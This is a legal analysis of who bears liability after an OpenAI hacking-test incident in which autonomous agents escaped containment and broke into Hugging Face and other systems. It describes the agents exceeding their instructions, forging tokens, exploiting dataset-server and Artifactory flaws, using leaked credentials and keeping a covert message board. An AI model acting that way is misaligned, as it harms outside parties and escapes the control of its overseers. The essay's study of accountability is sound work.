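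Bessent was mainly rejecting the idea that the government should protect AI companies from liability. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent refused to make the government a "liability shield". On September 15 he had told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). He didn't name an offence in either statement, and as Treasury Secretary he doesn't decide whom the Justice Department prosecutes. When CNBC asked him about action against OpenAI, he said that would be a question for a new AI czar.

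On September 14, President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He did not say which law he meant. His Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's briefing *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that the order creates no new offences. It applies only where access is already illegal, so prosecutors would still need to show intent, which they cannot easily find at OpenAI.

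### Treating an agent as an employee

One way to close the gap is to change who counts as part of a company. Slabe describes a proposal by law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who thinks it is obsolete to assume that companies can act only through people. Diamantis would count an AI's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. In effect, the AI would become an employee, and *respondeat superior* would apply to its conduct.

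OpenAI plainly had control in the relevant sense, since it built the models, set the tasks and could stop the runs. Whether it benefited is more debatable, because it wanted the test results but the break-in produced nothing useful to it. American courts generally require only that an employee meant, at least in part, to benefit the employer, even if the employer gained nothing. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the agents were trying to complete work OpenAI had given them. OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that the agents exceeded their instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court held a company criminally liable for the conduct of an employee who had acted against its express policy.

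The agents' state of mind would be harder to establish. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct. The July attack suits this approach unusually well because the agents wrote down their reasoning. One noted that its instructions did not cover "external HF" and then went ahead, which would be strong evidence of knowledge in a human employee. A court would have to decide whether to treat such text as knowledge or only as output that resembles it. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in a white paper cited by Above the Law that legal intent should depend on how a system functions, not on whether it has an inner life.

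### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe instead proposes a new offence modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes it a crime for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud. The prosecution must prove that someone associated with the organisation, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation, but does not have to prove that any manager knew. The organisation is then guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, which it has to prove only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

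Slabe would replace the fraud in the offence with harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deployment. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the AI knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially helping to cause it.

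Slabe gives three reasons for preferring his rule to Diamantis's repair. One is that *respondeat superior* attributes the agent's act to the company, and the quality of the company's safeguards has no bearing on its guilt. If OpenAI had taken every sensible precaution and one agent had still escaped, it could be convicted under Diamantis's rule but would be acquitted under Slabe's. This is his best reason, because most of the moral case against OpenAI is about how it ran the test.

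Slabe also objects that an AI has no state of mind and that the patterns Diamantis would use to infer one may be hard to prove. He cites METR's account of how complex and expensive such an investigation is. The objection is weaker for the July attack, because investigators read the agents' reasoning, but future models may not write out their reasoning so openly.

The third reason is that prosecutors would not have to show that an AI's behaviour met the elements of a human crime. They would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system. This makes the offence simpler but also much wider than section 199, which requires that somebody committed a fraud. Many harmful acts are not crimes. A developer could be prosecuted because its agent lost a customer's savings through poor but honest investment advice, if the loss passed the threshold. Congress could narrow the offence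 to conduct that would be criminal if a person did it knowingly, but prosecutors would then have to make some of the comparison with human crimes that Slabe wants to avoid.

### The July attack under Slabe's offence

OpenAI could not face this charge over the Hugging Face attack, because the Constitution bars Congress from applying a new criminal law to earlier conduct. The attack is still a useful test of the proposal.

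Prosecutors could easily prove that OpenAI's agents caused harm. Whether the harm was serious enough would depend on the threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. One of the CFAA's thresholds is a loss of $5,000 within a year, which the cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators would almost certainly exceed. The threshold for catastrophic risk in California's 2025 law on frontier AI is far higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The case would fail under a threshold like that, or under one based on physical injury.

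OpenAI would also meet the requirement that it developed and deployed the system, but only because Slabe's wording covers internal use, since the research model was never released. The requirement would be harder to apply to Meta, which could argue that its testing contractor, Irregular, was the one using its model. A statute would need to specify whether giving a model to a contractor counts as deploying it.

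The trial would therefore be mostly about OpenAI's precautions. The company could point to the test environment, the repairs it made on July 5 and 6, and the tests' value for safety. The prosecution would answer with the restart on July 7 and the monitoring software that OpenAI had not extended to these tests. It could also use the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* treats one of that paper's results as a warning of what followed. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the experiments, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned ones. This was a warning that agents would stray from their assigned target, but not that they would attack another company.

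The reversed burden would matter most where the record is incomplete. For example, the record does not show how OpenAI's internal team responded to the message board in late May. In a negligence case, the claimant would have to find that out. Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI would have to produce the messages and approvals itself, and a jury that could not tell whether the staff had acted reasonably would have to convict. Based on public information, OpenAI would probably fail to prove its defence, mainly because of the July 7 restart, though records showing a careful assessment before the restart could change that.

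### Fairness to the defendant

Slabe calls his proposal "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but under this proposal the company would have to disprove carelessness, the only blameworthy part of the offence. Some careful companies would fail to do so because their records were incomplete. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because, he argues, convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. Reversing the burden would cause the same problem to a lesser extent.

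He answers that the company holds the evidence. He adds that American law already accepts something similar, citing *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally committed. Park ran a supermarket chain that stored food in a rat-infested warehouse, and federal inspectors had warned him about it. Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

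These cases support a duty to prevent harm better than they support reversing the burden of proof. The Court in *Park* required the defendant only to produce some evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The government then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. Park was fined only $250, and Slabe accepts that the Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Slabe's other American example is the law under which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. That law requires the government to prove that the failure was wilful.

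Congress could probably still reverse the burden of proof. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proved every element of the crime. Reversing the burden is also easier to justify for a company than for a person, since a company cannot go to prison and decides what records it keeps. But the rule from *Park* would be a fairer compromise. OpenAI would have to produce evidence of its precautions from its own files, and prosecutors would then have to prove that those precautions were inadequate.

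A company also needs to know in advance what the law requires. "Reasonable precautions" gives little guidance in an industry without settled standards for testing hacking agents, and criminal penalties make that uncertainty more serious than it is in a negligence case. Section 199 is just as vague, but the British government has published guidance on it, including on risk assessment, training and monitoring. Companies have also had decades to learn how to control fraud. A regulator could write similar guidance for AI tests and update it as models improve. Until then, Slabe is too optimistic in saying that a responsible developer would have "little to worry about".

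### Disclosure and punishment

Criminal liability could also make companies more secretive. Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own long technical report. Ohm compared the report to an indictment, which shows why a defence lawyer might have stopped OpenAI from publishing it. Anthropic searched its old test records voluntarily, but a company might prefer not to look if such records could lead to a conviction.

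Slabe thinks voluntary disclosure is already too weak a basis for accountability. He cites a July 24 Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by two House members, would require incident reports and independent audits. Under such a duty, a company could not simply stay quiet. American companies, unlike individuals, also have no constitutional right to withhold documents that incriminate them.

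The proposed defence also gives companies a reason to keep better records. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it, because a written analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. The risk that companies won't disclose incidents remains serious for minor ones that nobody outside the company has noticed. A law could reduce this risk by treating companies that report promptly more leniently, but Slabe does not include such a provision.

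Fines also may not change how AI companies behave. A company racing to release a model may accept a fine as a cost of doing business, and shareholders pay it, not the managers who made the decision. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, with fines in the tens of millions for employers and up to 25 years in prison for their officers. He uses that experience to show that governments can pass such laws, but offers no evidence that the laws reduced deaths. He concedes that such offences rarely lead to convictions, but says they are meant to change how an industry treats risk, not to increase prosecutions.

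A court can do more than impose a fine. As a condition of probation, a judge could forbid a company to restart a hacking test after an escape until an outside inspector had approved the new safeguards. Such an order might cost OpenAI very little, but it would govern the kind of decision its staff made on July 7.

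## The share of platforms, software suppliers and exposed customers

A civil court can consider what everyone involved did, whereas a criminal court trying OpenAI would judge only OpenAI's conduct, because a victim's carelessness is no defence to a crime. Menghini (2026) named the human being as the main party responsible in *Es el precio a pagar*, the day after OpenAI's admission, but people at several organisations had made the attack easier. Hugging Face's servers ran a command hidden in an uploaded dataset. Flaws in JFrog's Artifactory gave the agents a way onto the internet. A customer of Modal ran an application without a login, and users of Hugging Face and Organization 1 had left credentials where anyone could read them.

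OpenAI's technical report doesn't blame any of these parties, but it records their weaknesses. Credentials were "publicly exposed", and the Modal application "did not require authentication". OpenAI's lawyers could use that record to argue that others should share the loss.

Someone else's carelessness would not clear OpenAI, because American courts accept that one harm can have several legal causes. To shift part of the loss to another company, OpenAI would have to show that the company controlled the weakness, could have foreseen that someone would exploit it, owed Hugging Face a duty of care, and contributed to the loss. Hugging Face could bear part of its own loss if it failed to take reasonable care to protect itself, even if it owed no duty to anyone else.

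A party can be at fault even if its lapse only gave an intruder an opening. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked in the hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes and should have guarded against intruders, but had let the building's security decline. But if the intruder would have got in just as easily another way, the lapse hardly contributed to the harm.

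### Hugging Face

Hugging Face controlled the servers that the agents broke into. These servers open datasets that strangers upload so that visitors can preview them. OpenAI's report describes three ways the agents abused the servers. One used HDF5, a file format that lets a dataset refer to data stored in other files. An agent made a dataset that referred to files on Hugging Face's server, and the server returned their contents, including passwords. Another agent put a command in a dataset's description, and the server ran it. The third method made a server return part of its memory along with the data the agent had requested.

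Any company that opens strangers' files should expect some of them to be malicious. Hugging Face had particular reason to, since JFrog's security researchers had found about 100 malicious models on the platform in 2024. A standard precaution is to process such files in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a hidden command can do little. OpenAI's report describes the expression that ran the agent's command as "unsandboxed". That is fairly good evidence of a lapse by Hugging Face, though OpenAI has the most to gain from finding one.

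The way the agents spread from one server to other systems may count more heavily against Hugging Face, because a careful company plans for an attacker taking over one of its machines. A compromised server held a token that could be used to read the key to the tool managing access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work together). With that key, an agent listed about 54 systems it might connect to. Agents also obtained the material Hugging Face uses to sign its login tokens, and forged a token to download a user's private file. If the server had held fewer permissions, the first break-in would have done less damage.

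The 14 user credentials are a smaller matter. Whoever published them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site was careless first, but Hugging Face had issued them and so was well placed to recognise and cancel them. Platforms that host code commonly scan public files for leaked credentials. If Hugging Face didn't, or didn't act on the results, a jury could count that against it. Agents had found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so the problem went beyond one dataset.

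The credentials may not have made much difference, however. Hugging Face lets the public open accounts and upload datasets, so an attacker could have tried the same method with a new account. Agents working through Artifactory might have found registering an account harder than using a working credential, but the flaws in the dataset servers mattered far more to the break-in.

Hugging Face's response is the best argument for giving it a small share of the responsibility. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and stop the activity before OpenAI contacted it. Under American law, victims should take reasonable steps to limit a loss once they discover it, and Hugging Face did so without knowing whose agents it was facing.

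The attack was also harder to resist than an ordinary one. Willison called it "very sophisticated". According to Europa Press' *Las reglas del juego han cambiado* (2026), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the agents' actions had come from various internet addresses in a very short time. Wolf expects attacks like this to become one of the most common kinds, and said companies had not yet realised the rules had changed. He has an interest in presenting the attack as new, but the speed and number of the agents' attempts support him. His prediction will also make it harder for Hugging Face to call the next such attack unforeseeable.

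Hugging Face was a victim of the incident, but it also owed its users a duty of care. The owner of a private dataset that the agents read could bring claims against Hugging Face for its weak server security and against OpenAI for the agents' actions. A platform's terms of use often limit what it has to pay, so a user who blamed both companies might still prefer to sue OpenAI.

### JFrog

JFrog wrote Artifactory, but OpenAI ran its own copy and decided which agents could use it. OpenAI made that copy part of the test's containment by placing it between hacking agents and the internet, and JFrog had no say in that decision.

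On July 6, OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog in how Artifactory renewed access tokens, the digital passes that tell a program what a user may do. An agent had submitted an ordinary token for renewal together with a forged administrator's token. The forged token's signature was invalid, but Artifactory returned a valid token with an administrator's powers. Checking signatures is a basic part of such a system, so this flaw is the best evidence that JFrog was careless.

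However, the agents escaped through a different flaw on July 8, less than two and a half days after OpenAI made its report. They would still have got out if JFrog had repaired the reported flaw instantly, so JFrog's response to the report cannot have caused the loss at Hugging Face. To blame JFrog, OpenAI would have to argue that it should have found the July 8 flaw before anyone reported it.

An earlier warning from OpenAI might have given JFrog more time to fix Artifactory. On May 26, agents reached the internet by getting Artifactory to request outside addresses for them, a type of attack called server-side request forgery. OpenAI's report records no warning to JFrog about this. JFrog says OpenAI's security team disclosed the vulnerabilities "responsibly and immediately". That is plausible for the flaws the security team found in July, but hardly for one that agents had used six weeks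 earlier. If OpenAI's staff understood in May how the agents had reached the internet, they could have given JFrog a reason to examine the part of Artifactory that fetches outside addresses. In that case, OpenAI would be responsible for the failure to warn JFrog, and JFrog's share of the responsibility would be smaller.

The number of flaws is evidence against JFrog, but it isn't decisive. Willison found eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for one version of Artifactory, which is a lot for software that many companies trust with their own programs. But complicated software usually contains undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI's agents searched with far more computing power than a supplier's testers or ordinary attackers would use. A court would need to know what testing JFrog had done and how easily that testing should have found each flaw.

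JFrog did have notice of one kind of attack. BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* describes a critical flaw, catalogued in 2024, that let attackers plant malicious code among the packages Artifactory had saved. In July 2026 an agent exploited a new flaw in a similar attack on OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, so that a request for a trusted CyberGym file could have returned the agent's file instead. But OpenAI found that this attack, which targeted its own systems, had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack could therefore matter in a dispute between OpenAI and JFrog, but it shouldn't affect how a court divides Hugging Face's loss.

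The same advisory told companies that ran their own copies to turn off anonymous access, or at least anonymous users' permission to add files, before installing the patch. That advice was for the 2024 flaw, which OpenAI may have patched long before the incident. But anyone running Artifactory should have learned from it that letting users write without logging in is risky, and the agents used that kind of access to rebuild their message board on July 8. Customers choose these settings themselves, so OpenAI would find it difficult to blame JFrog for the message board.

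JFrog's duties to Hugging Face are also doubtful. Software licences usually disclaim most liability for flaws and cap the rest, which would limit a claim by OpenAI. Hugging Face had not agreed to such terms for OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, but it would face the rule against recovering purely financial losses. It would also have to persuade a court that JFrog owed a duty of care to companies that a JFrog customer's agents might attack. On the present evidence, JFrog's share of the loss at Hugging Face should be very small or nothing.

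JFrog could find it harder to defend itself after a future attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned in September that attackers were reportedly exploiting another Artifactory flaw. The affected versions included the one whose notes credited OpenAI with eight discoveries. Nothing links the exploited flaw to OpenAI's agents, but JFrog and its customers can no longer treat an attack through Artifactory as a remote possibility.

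### Modal and its customer

Early news reports did not always distinguish Modal from its customer, although a cloud company and its customers protect different things. Nolan (2026) mentioned the customer in the headline of *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* but wrote that the agents had "breached a second technology company" and identified it as Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) also counted a second hacked company, although Modal's technology chief had confirmed only that an agent had hacked a customer's asset.

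Cloud companies call this division "shared responsibility". The host secures the system that all its customers use, and each customer secures what it puts there. The customer's share depends on the service. A business that rents a bare virtual machine usually has to maintain the operating system as well as its own programs, while one that uses a finished service, such as online email, has little to do beyond managing its accounts and passwords. Modal is between these, since it runs the machines and its customers supply the programs.

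| What needs protecting | Who normally protects it on a service like Modal's | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines and the host's network | The host | No reported breach |
| Barriers between customers | The host | They held, according to Modal |
| The customer's program | The customer | An agent took control of its container |
| Access to the program | The customer | Anyone on the internet could use it without logging in |

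Modal has a strong defence under this division. In its report, OpenAI repeats Modal's denial of any breach without disputing it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* also attributes the exposure to the customer's configuration, not Modal's infrastructure. These accounts rely largely on Modal's own statements, but OpenAI would have had reason to mention a failure at Modal if it had found one.

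A host could do more than keep its customers apart. It could make new applications private by default, warn customers whose applications accept code from strangers, or watch for applications that suddenly start sending stolen credentials around the internet. These would be sensible services, but a host that inspected everything its customers did would create a privacy problem. Without a warning that this application was dangerous, Modal probably owed Hugging Face no duty to intervene.

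Its customer is easier to criticise, because someone who offers the public a test of hacking ability such as CyberGym has more reason than most to expect hackers. The customer may have left access open deliberately, for example to let researchers try the test, but could have required a login or restricted the application's connections to other computers.

It is less clear whether the customer owed Hugging Face anything, because the customer didn't attack Hugging Face and had no control over the agents. Two old Californian cases suggest how a court might approach this. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left the key in a parked car, and a thief drove off in it and injured a stranger. The California Supreme Court held that the driver had no duty to protect the stranger from the thief's bad driving. In *Richardson v. Ham*, a year later, the owners of a bulldozer had left it unlocked on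 a hilltop, where some young men started it and couldn't stop it. The same court held that the owners did have a duty to people it might injure, because it considered a bulldozer more dangerous in untrained hands than a car and more likely to tempt meddlers.

Hugging Face would compare the application to the bulldozer, because a program that runs strangers' code is useful to anyone who wants to attack other computers and hide where the attack comes from. The customer would reply that open computing services are as common as parked cars, and that the agents went beyond what it had offered by taking full control of the container instead of just submitting code to the test. The car comparison seems to fit ordinary web services better, but a service that runs code for anyone is not quite ordinary, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

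The customer's lapse also contributed less to the loss than the use of its application suggests. One agent used the application to download the large private CyberGym file on July 12, but another downloaded the same file through Artifactory that evening, so the agents didn't need the application to take it. The application mattered more when the agents connected it to Hugging Face's private network, which let them get around restrictions on the company's source code. But they relied on network credentials they had taken from Hugging Face to do this, and might have connected another machine instead.

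The contract between Modal and its customer would not limit Hugging Face's rights, because Hugging Face never signed it. Cloud contracts commonly make the customer responsible for what runs in its account, require it to cover claims against the host that arise from its use, and cap the host's liability at an amount linked to the customer's fees. These terms determine which of the two pays when someone sues them. Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses to check whether their cloud suppliers must notify them if an incident elsewhere on a shared platform reaches their systems. Such a requirement would help Modal's other customers, but not Hugging Face.

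### The user of Organization 1

The user of Organization 1 controlled only an account and its password. Leaving a working password in public view is careless, and the user could have prevented its misuse with almost no effort by changing it. But the user might not have known about the leak, especially if someone else had posted the password.

Most people could foresee that a stranger with the password might read or alter what was in the account. Agents using the account to prepare an attack on another company would be much harder to foresee. The user probably owed duties mainly to Organization 1, under its terms of service, and to anyone whose private files were in the account. A duty to Hugging Face would be hard to establish.

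The account gave the agents storage, which they could have found elsewhere. They had already been inside Hugging Face for two days when they used one of the stored files, a Ruby package, to take control of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory on July 13. The stored files later helped investigators connect the attack to OpenAI. Although that was luck and not a defence, it is another reason to think the account did Hugging Face little harm.

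Organization 1 itself bears even less responsibility. It could have scanned for exposed passwords or suspicious files, but nobody has published evidence that it ignored a warning.

### Whether an open door excuses the intruder

Walking into a stranger's house without permission is trespassing even if the door is open, and poor protection on other people's computers likewise does not excuse the agents. Dans put an open door in the title of his July article, but he was referring to the way out of OpenAI's insufficiently isolated system, so on his account the first security lapse was at OpenAI.

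The Morris worm case supports the objection. The worm spread partly through flaws in common email and user-lookup software and partly by guessing weak passwords. The court that upheld Morris's conviction treated the flaws as an unauthorised way in, and the failure to repair them had not given him permission to use them.

An application without a login is a more difficult case, because some applications are meant to be open to the public. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting web pages that anyone could view without a password probably did not violate the federal hacking law. By the same reasoning, an agent that only visited the CyberGym application, or used it as its owner intended, might have done nothing wrong. Taking control of the container and using it to attack Hugging Face plainly went beyond that.

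Publishing a password does not give everyone permission to use it either. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the same appeal court upheld a conviction in a case where former employees had used a current employee's login to enter the company's database. The company had withdrawn their own access, and the current employee's agreement to lend the login wasn't enough without the company's permission. The owners of the exposed Hugging Face credentials hadn't agreed to lend them to anyone.

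So the agents' entry was wrongful in most of these systems, however poor the security was. A court could accept that and still make Hugging Face bear part of its loss, because in a negligence claim a victim's failure to protect itself can reduce its damages without making the defendant's conduct acceptable. Critics are right that an unlocked door gives nobody a right to enter. This refutes the claim that OpenAI owes nothing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should pay for the whole loss.

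One exception could be important here, because American courts have traditionally not let a victim's carelessness reduce what a deliberate wrongdoer owes. OpenAI would say that no person there intended the break-in and that the claim is about carelessness at most. If a court instead treated the agents like employees and attributed their conduct to OpenAI, the break-in would look deliberate, and Hugging Face's own lapses might not reduce the payment. OpenAI's statement that no human directed the agents could therefore affect how much it owes as well as whether it is liable.

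In *Las reglas y la casa de la IA*, Cornejo (2026) discusses who should set the limits when an AI browses the internet. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was best placed to prevent the harm. In July, it could have limited all its agents at once by disconnecting Artifactory, while Hugging Face could protect only its own platform and each account holder only one password. Asking millions of people never to leave a credential exposed is much less reliable than asking one developer not to let hacking agents reach those people.

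Other people's precautions still matter, because criminals who run their own agents won't obey a developer's limits. A human attacker might never notice one forgotten password among millions of public files, but agents can search those files with little effort and share what they find. Platforms will have to meet a higher standard as such searches become common, but it would be unfair to judge what they did before July by that standard.

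### How a court would divide the loss

Under comparative fault, a court can turn these judgements into percentages of responsibility. Juries generally consider how careless each party was, including what it knew about the danger, and how much its conduct contributed to the loss. They have no formula, so two juries could hear the same evidence and choose different figures.

Suppose a jury put 80% of the fault for Hugging Face's losses on OpenAI, 15% on Hugging Face and 5% on Modal's customer. These figures are invented, but the order is reasonable. OpenAI had watched agents take over Artifactory and then restarted its tests. Hugging Face had left flaws in servers that open strangers' files, but OpenAI gave it no warning about the agents until July 20. The customer had left its application open, but the agents could have carried out most of the attack without it.

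Hugging Face would bear $150,000 of the loss itself, because a victim can't recover its own share. Who pays the remaining $850,000 depends on whether each defendant owes only its own share or can be made to cover the other's.

| | Each defendant pays only its own share | OpenAI can be made to cover the customer's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Hugging Face | $800,000 | $850,000 |
| The customer pays | $50,000 to Hugging Face | $50,000 to OpenAI, if OpenAI claims it back |
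| Hugging Face bears | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Hugging Face bears if the customer has no money | $200,000 | $150,000 |

If the customer has no money or insurance, Hugging Face loses the customer's $50,000 under the first rule, and OpenAI pays it under the second. The second rule protects victims better, but it can make a rich defendant pay for other people's mistakes.

California uses both rules. Since 1986, each defendant has owed only its own share of losses that have no market price, such as pain and suffering. For economic losses, including repair costs, a victim can still collect the full amount, minus the victim's own share, from any defendant at fault. If Hugging Face's $1 million loss consisted of repairs and investigators' fees, OpenAI would owe $850,000 under California law.

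This makes Hugging Face's own conduct far more important to OpenAI than anyone else's. Every percentage point of fault that a jury moved from OpenAI to Hugging Face would save OpenAI $10,000. Moving a point to the customer or JFrog wouldn't change what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. It would help only if OpenAI could recover the money from them, which would require proving that they were legally at fault, and that is doubtful for both.

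If the court decided that the customer had owed Hugging Face no duty, as in the stolen car case, the jury would assign the customer no fault and divide the whole loss between OpenAI and Hugging Face. If the jury kept the same 80 to 15 ratio between them, OpenAI's share would rise to about 84.2%, and it would owe roughly $842,000 with nobody to reimburse it. If the court treated the break-in as OpenAI's deliberate act, OpenAI could owe the full $1 million.

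Hugging Face's damages could be reduced even if OpenAI were strictly liable. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the Supreme Court of California allowed juries to reduce awards for a victim's carelessness even when the manufacturer of a defective product was strictly liable. A court could extend this rule to dangerous activities. OpenAI would then have to pay without proof that it was careless, but it could seek a smaller award by arguing that Hugging Face had been careless in securing its servers.

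The same percentages could lead to a different award in another state. Most states reduce the award as California does, although many deny any award to a victim who bears half or more of the fault, a limit well above Hugging Face's 15%. In Virginia and a few other places, under an older rule, a victim whose carelessness contributed to the loss normally cannot recover damages for negligence, so Hugging Face would receive nothing.

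## What businesses that run AI agents answer for

Most businesses that use AI agents did not build the underlying models. A shop might rent an agent from a software supplier that relies on a model from a developer such as OpenAI. The shop is then the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. Much of the commentary on the July attack was advice to deployers, and most of that advice began with the warning that a business cannot escape liability by saying its agent acted on its own.

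### "The AI did it"

Douglas Wood, a former partner at the law firm Reed Smith, writes in *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?* that "the AI did it" is not a defence. He thinks the people and organisations that design, authorise, deploy and supervise a technology are nearly always the first to answer for it. An adviser at the security company KnowBe4 reaches the same conclusion in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*. An agent may choose its own steps, but the business decided what the agent could access, which tools it had and what would stop it.

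In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information. According to *Who Owns the Agent?*, the airline argued in effect that the bot was responsible for its own mistake, and the tribunal ordered it to compensate the customer. The case involved about 800 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned what a company told its own customer, so it is weak authority on what a business owes a stranger.

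California's ban on using an AI's autonomy as a defence is more useful to a stranger. It applies to businesses that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it. But those businesses can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that they did not cause it, or that someone else was also at fault.

Wood accepts that losing one excuse does not make a deployer liable. Writing before OpenAI published its full report, he thought it might be too early to call the company negligent. He also leaves open how to divide blame between a developer and a deployer, though at one point he writes that any guilt "probably starts with the programmers who created the algorithms", which would put the developer first.

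### The UK regulators' warning

British regulators have taken a stricter position on consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces that law, told businesses in its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

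The comparison with employees goes further than Wood does, because vicarious liability applies even when an employer has trained its staff carefully. A commentary by the law firm RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, lists retailers among the businesses the guidance may affect most.

The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The forum published the paper on March 31, more than three months before the attack, and presented it as a contribution to debate, not as policy.

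The regulators kept to this position after the attack. The data protection regulator, the ICO, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about their tests of agents. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) quotes an ICO director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", but adds that the ICO had found nobody in breach. On October 30 the forum's members issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for consumers. When Meta launched one in Britain on November 24, the CMA (2026) said that it was subject to the same consumer rules as any other product.

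These warnings give limited help to someone in Hugging Face's position. Consumer law protects a business's customers, not a company whose servers the business's agent has entered. Data protection law can also protect people who have never dealt with the business, if its agent reads their personal information. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". But this rule does not settle how to determine each company's responsibilities along the supply chain, which the ICO lists as a difficulty.

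### A decision for the board

In November the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that a business and its senior managers remain responsible for its obligations when it uses agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. José Lagos, who teaches at the University of Chile, had made a similar argument about companies in general three days after OpenAI's admission. His *El incidente de OpenAI y Hugging Face* (2026) treats the use of agents as a matter of corporate governance that a board should not leave to its technology department.

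Lagos worries that technology staff, security staff, lawyers and suppliers may each hold an undefined part of the responsibility. He wants every deployment to have a named executive, a technical owner, clear criteria for stopping it, and a way to cut the agent off that doesn't depend on the model being controlled. He also wants directors to receive figures on the number of agents running, their permissions, the sensitive actions they take, the number of incidents and the time it takes to stop an agent.

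OpenAI's experience supports Lagos's case for stopping criteria, because OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear rule to follow on June 27. Giving directors figures would probably have helped less, because they would not have learned from a count of incidents why the message board mattered.

Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who lose such a case pay the company, so an outsider harmed by an agent would still have to sue the company itself. The outsider could offer the board's inattention as evidence of carelessness.

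### Why OpenAI's case is an imperfect precedent

In the July incident, OpenAI trained the models, chose the task, removed the safeguards, and hosted and monitored the agents, so Hugging Face could trace every important decision about the agents to one company. In ordinary use, a developer trains the model, a supplier may add tools and instructions, and the deployer chooses the task and the permissions. Each knows only part of what an investigator would want to know. A retailer that deploys an agent, for example, cannot inspect the training records that might show the model had learned to cheat, and the developer may not know which accounts the retailer has connected to the agent.

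The most damaging evidence against OpenAI is that it had watched its own agents escape. Most businesses that deploy agents have no comparable warning, and a retailer may have had no trouble with its agent before. Customers also usually receive a model with the safeguards that OpenAI left out of its test, so a retailer has some reason to expect better behaviour.

In another respect, a deployer is more exposed to liability than OpenAI was. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed system, but a retailer that uses a purchasing agent gives it real accounts and money from the first day. The retailer can't say it never expected the agent to deal with outsiders, since buying from them is the agent's job.

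### A purchasing agent and a stranger's password

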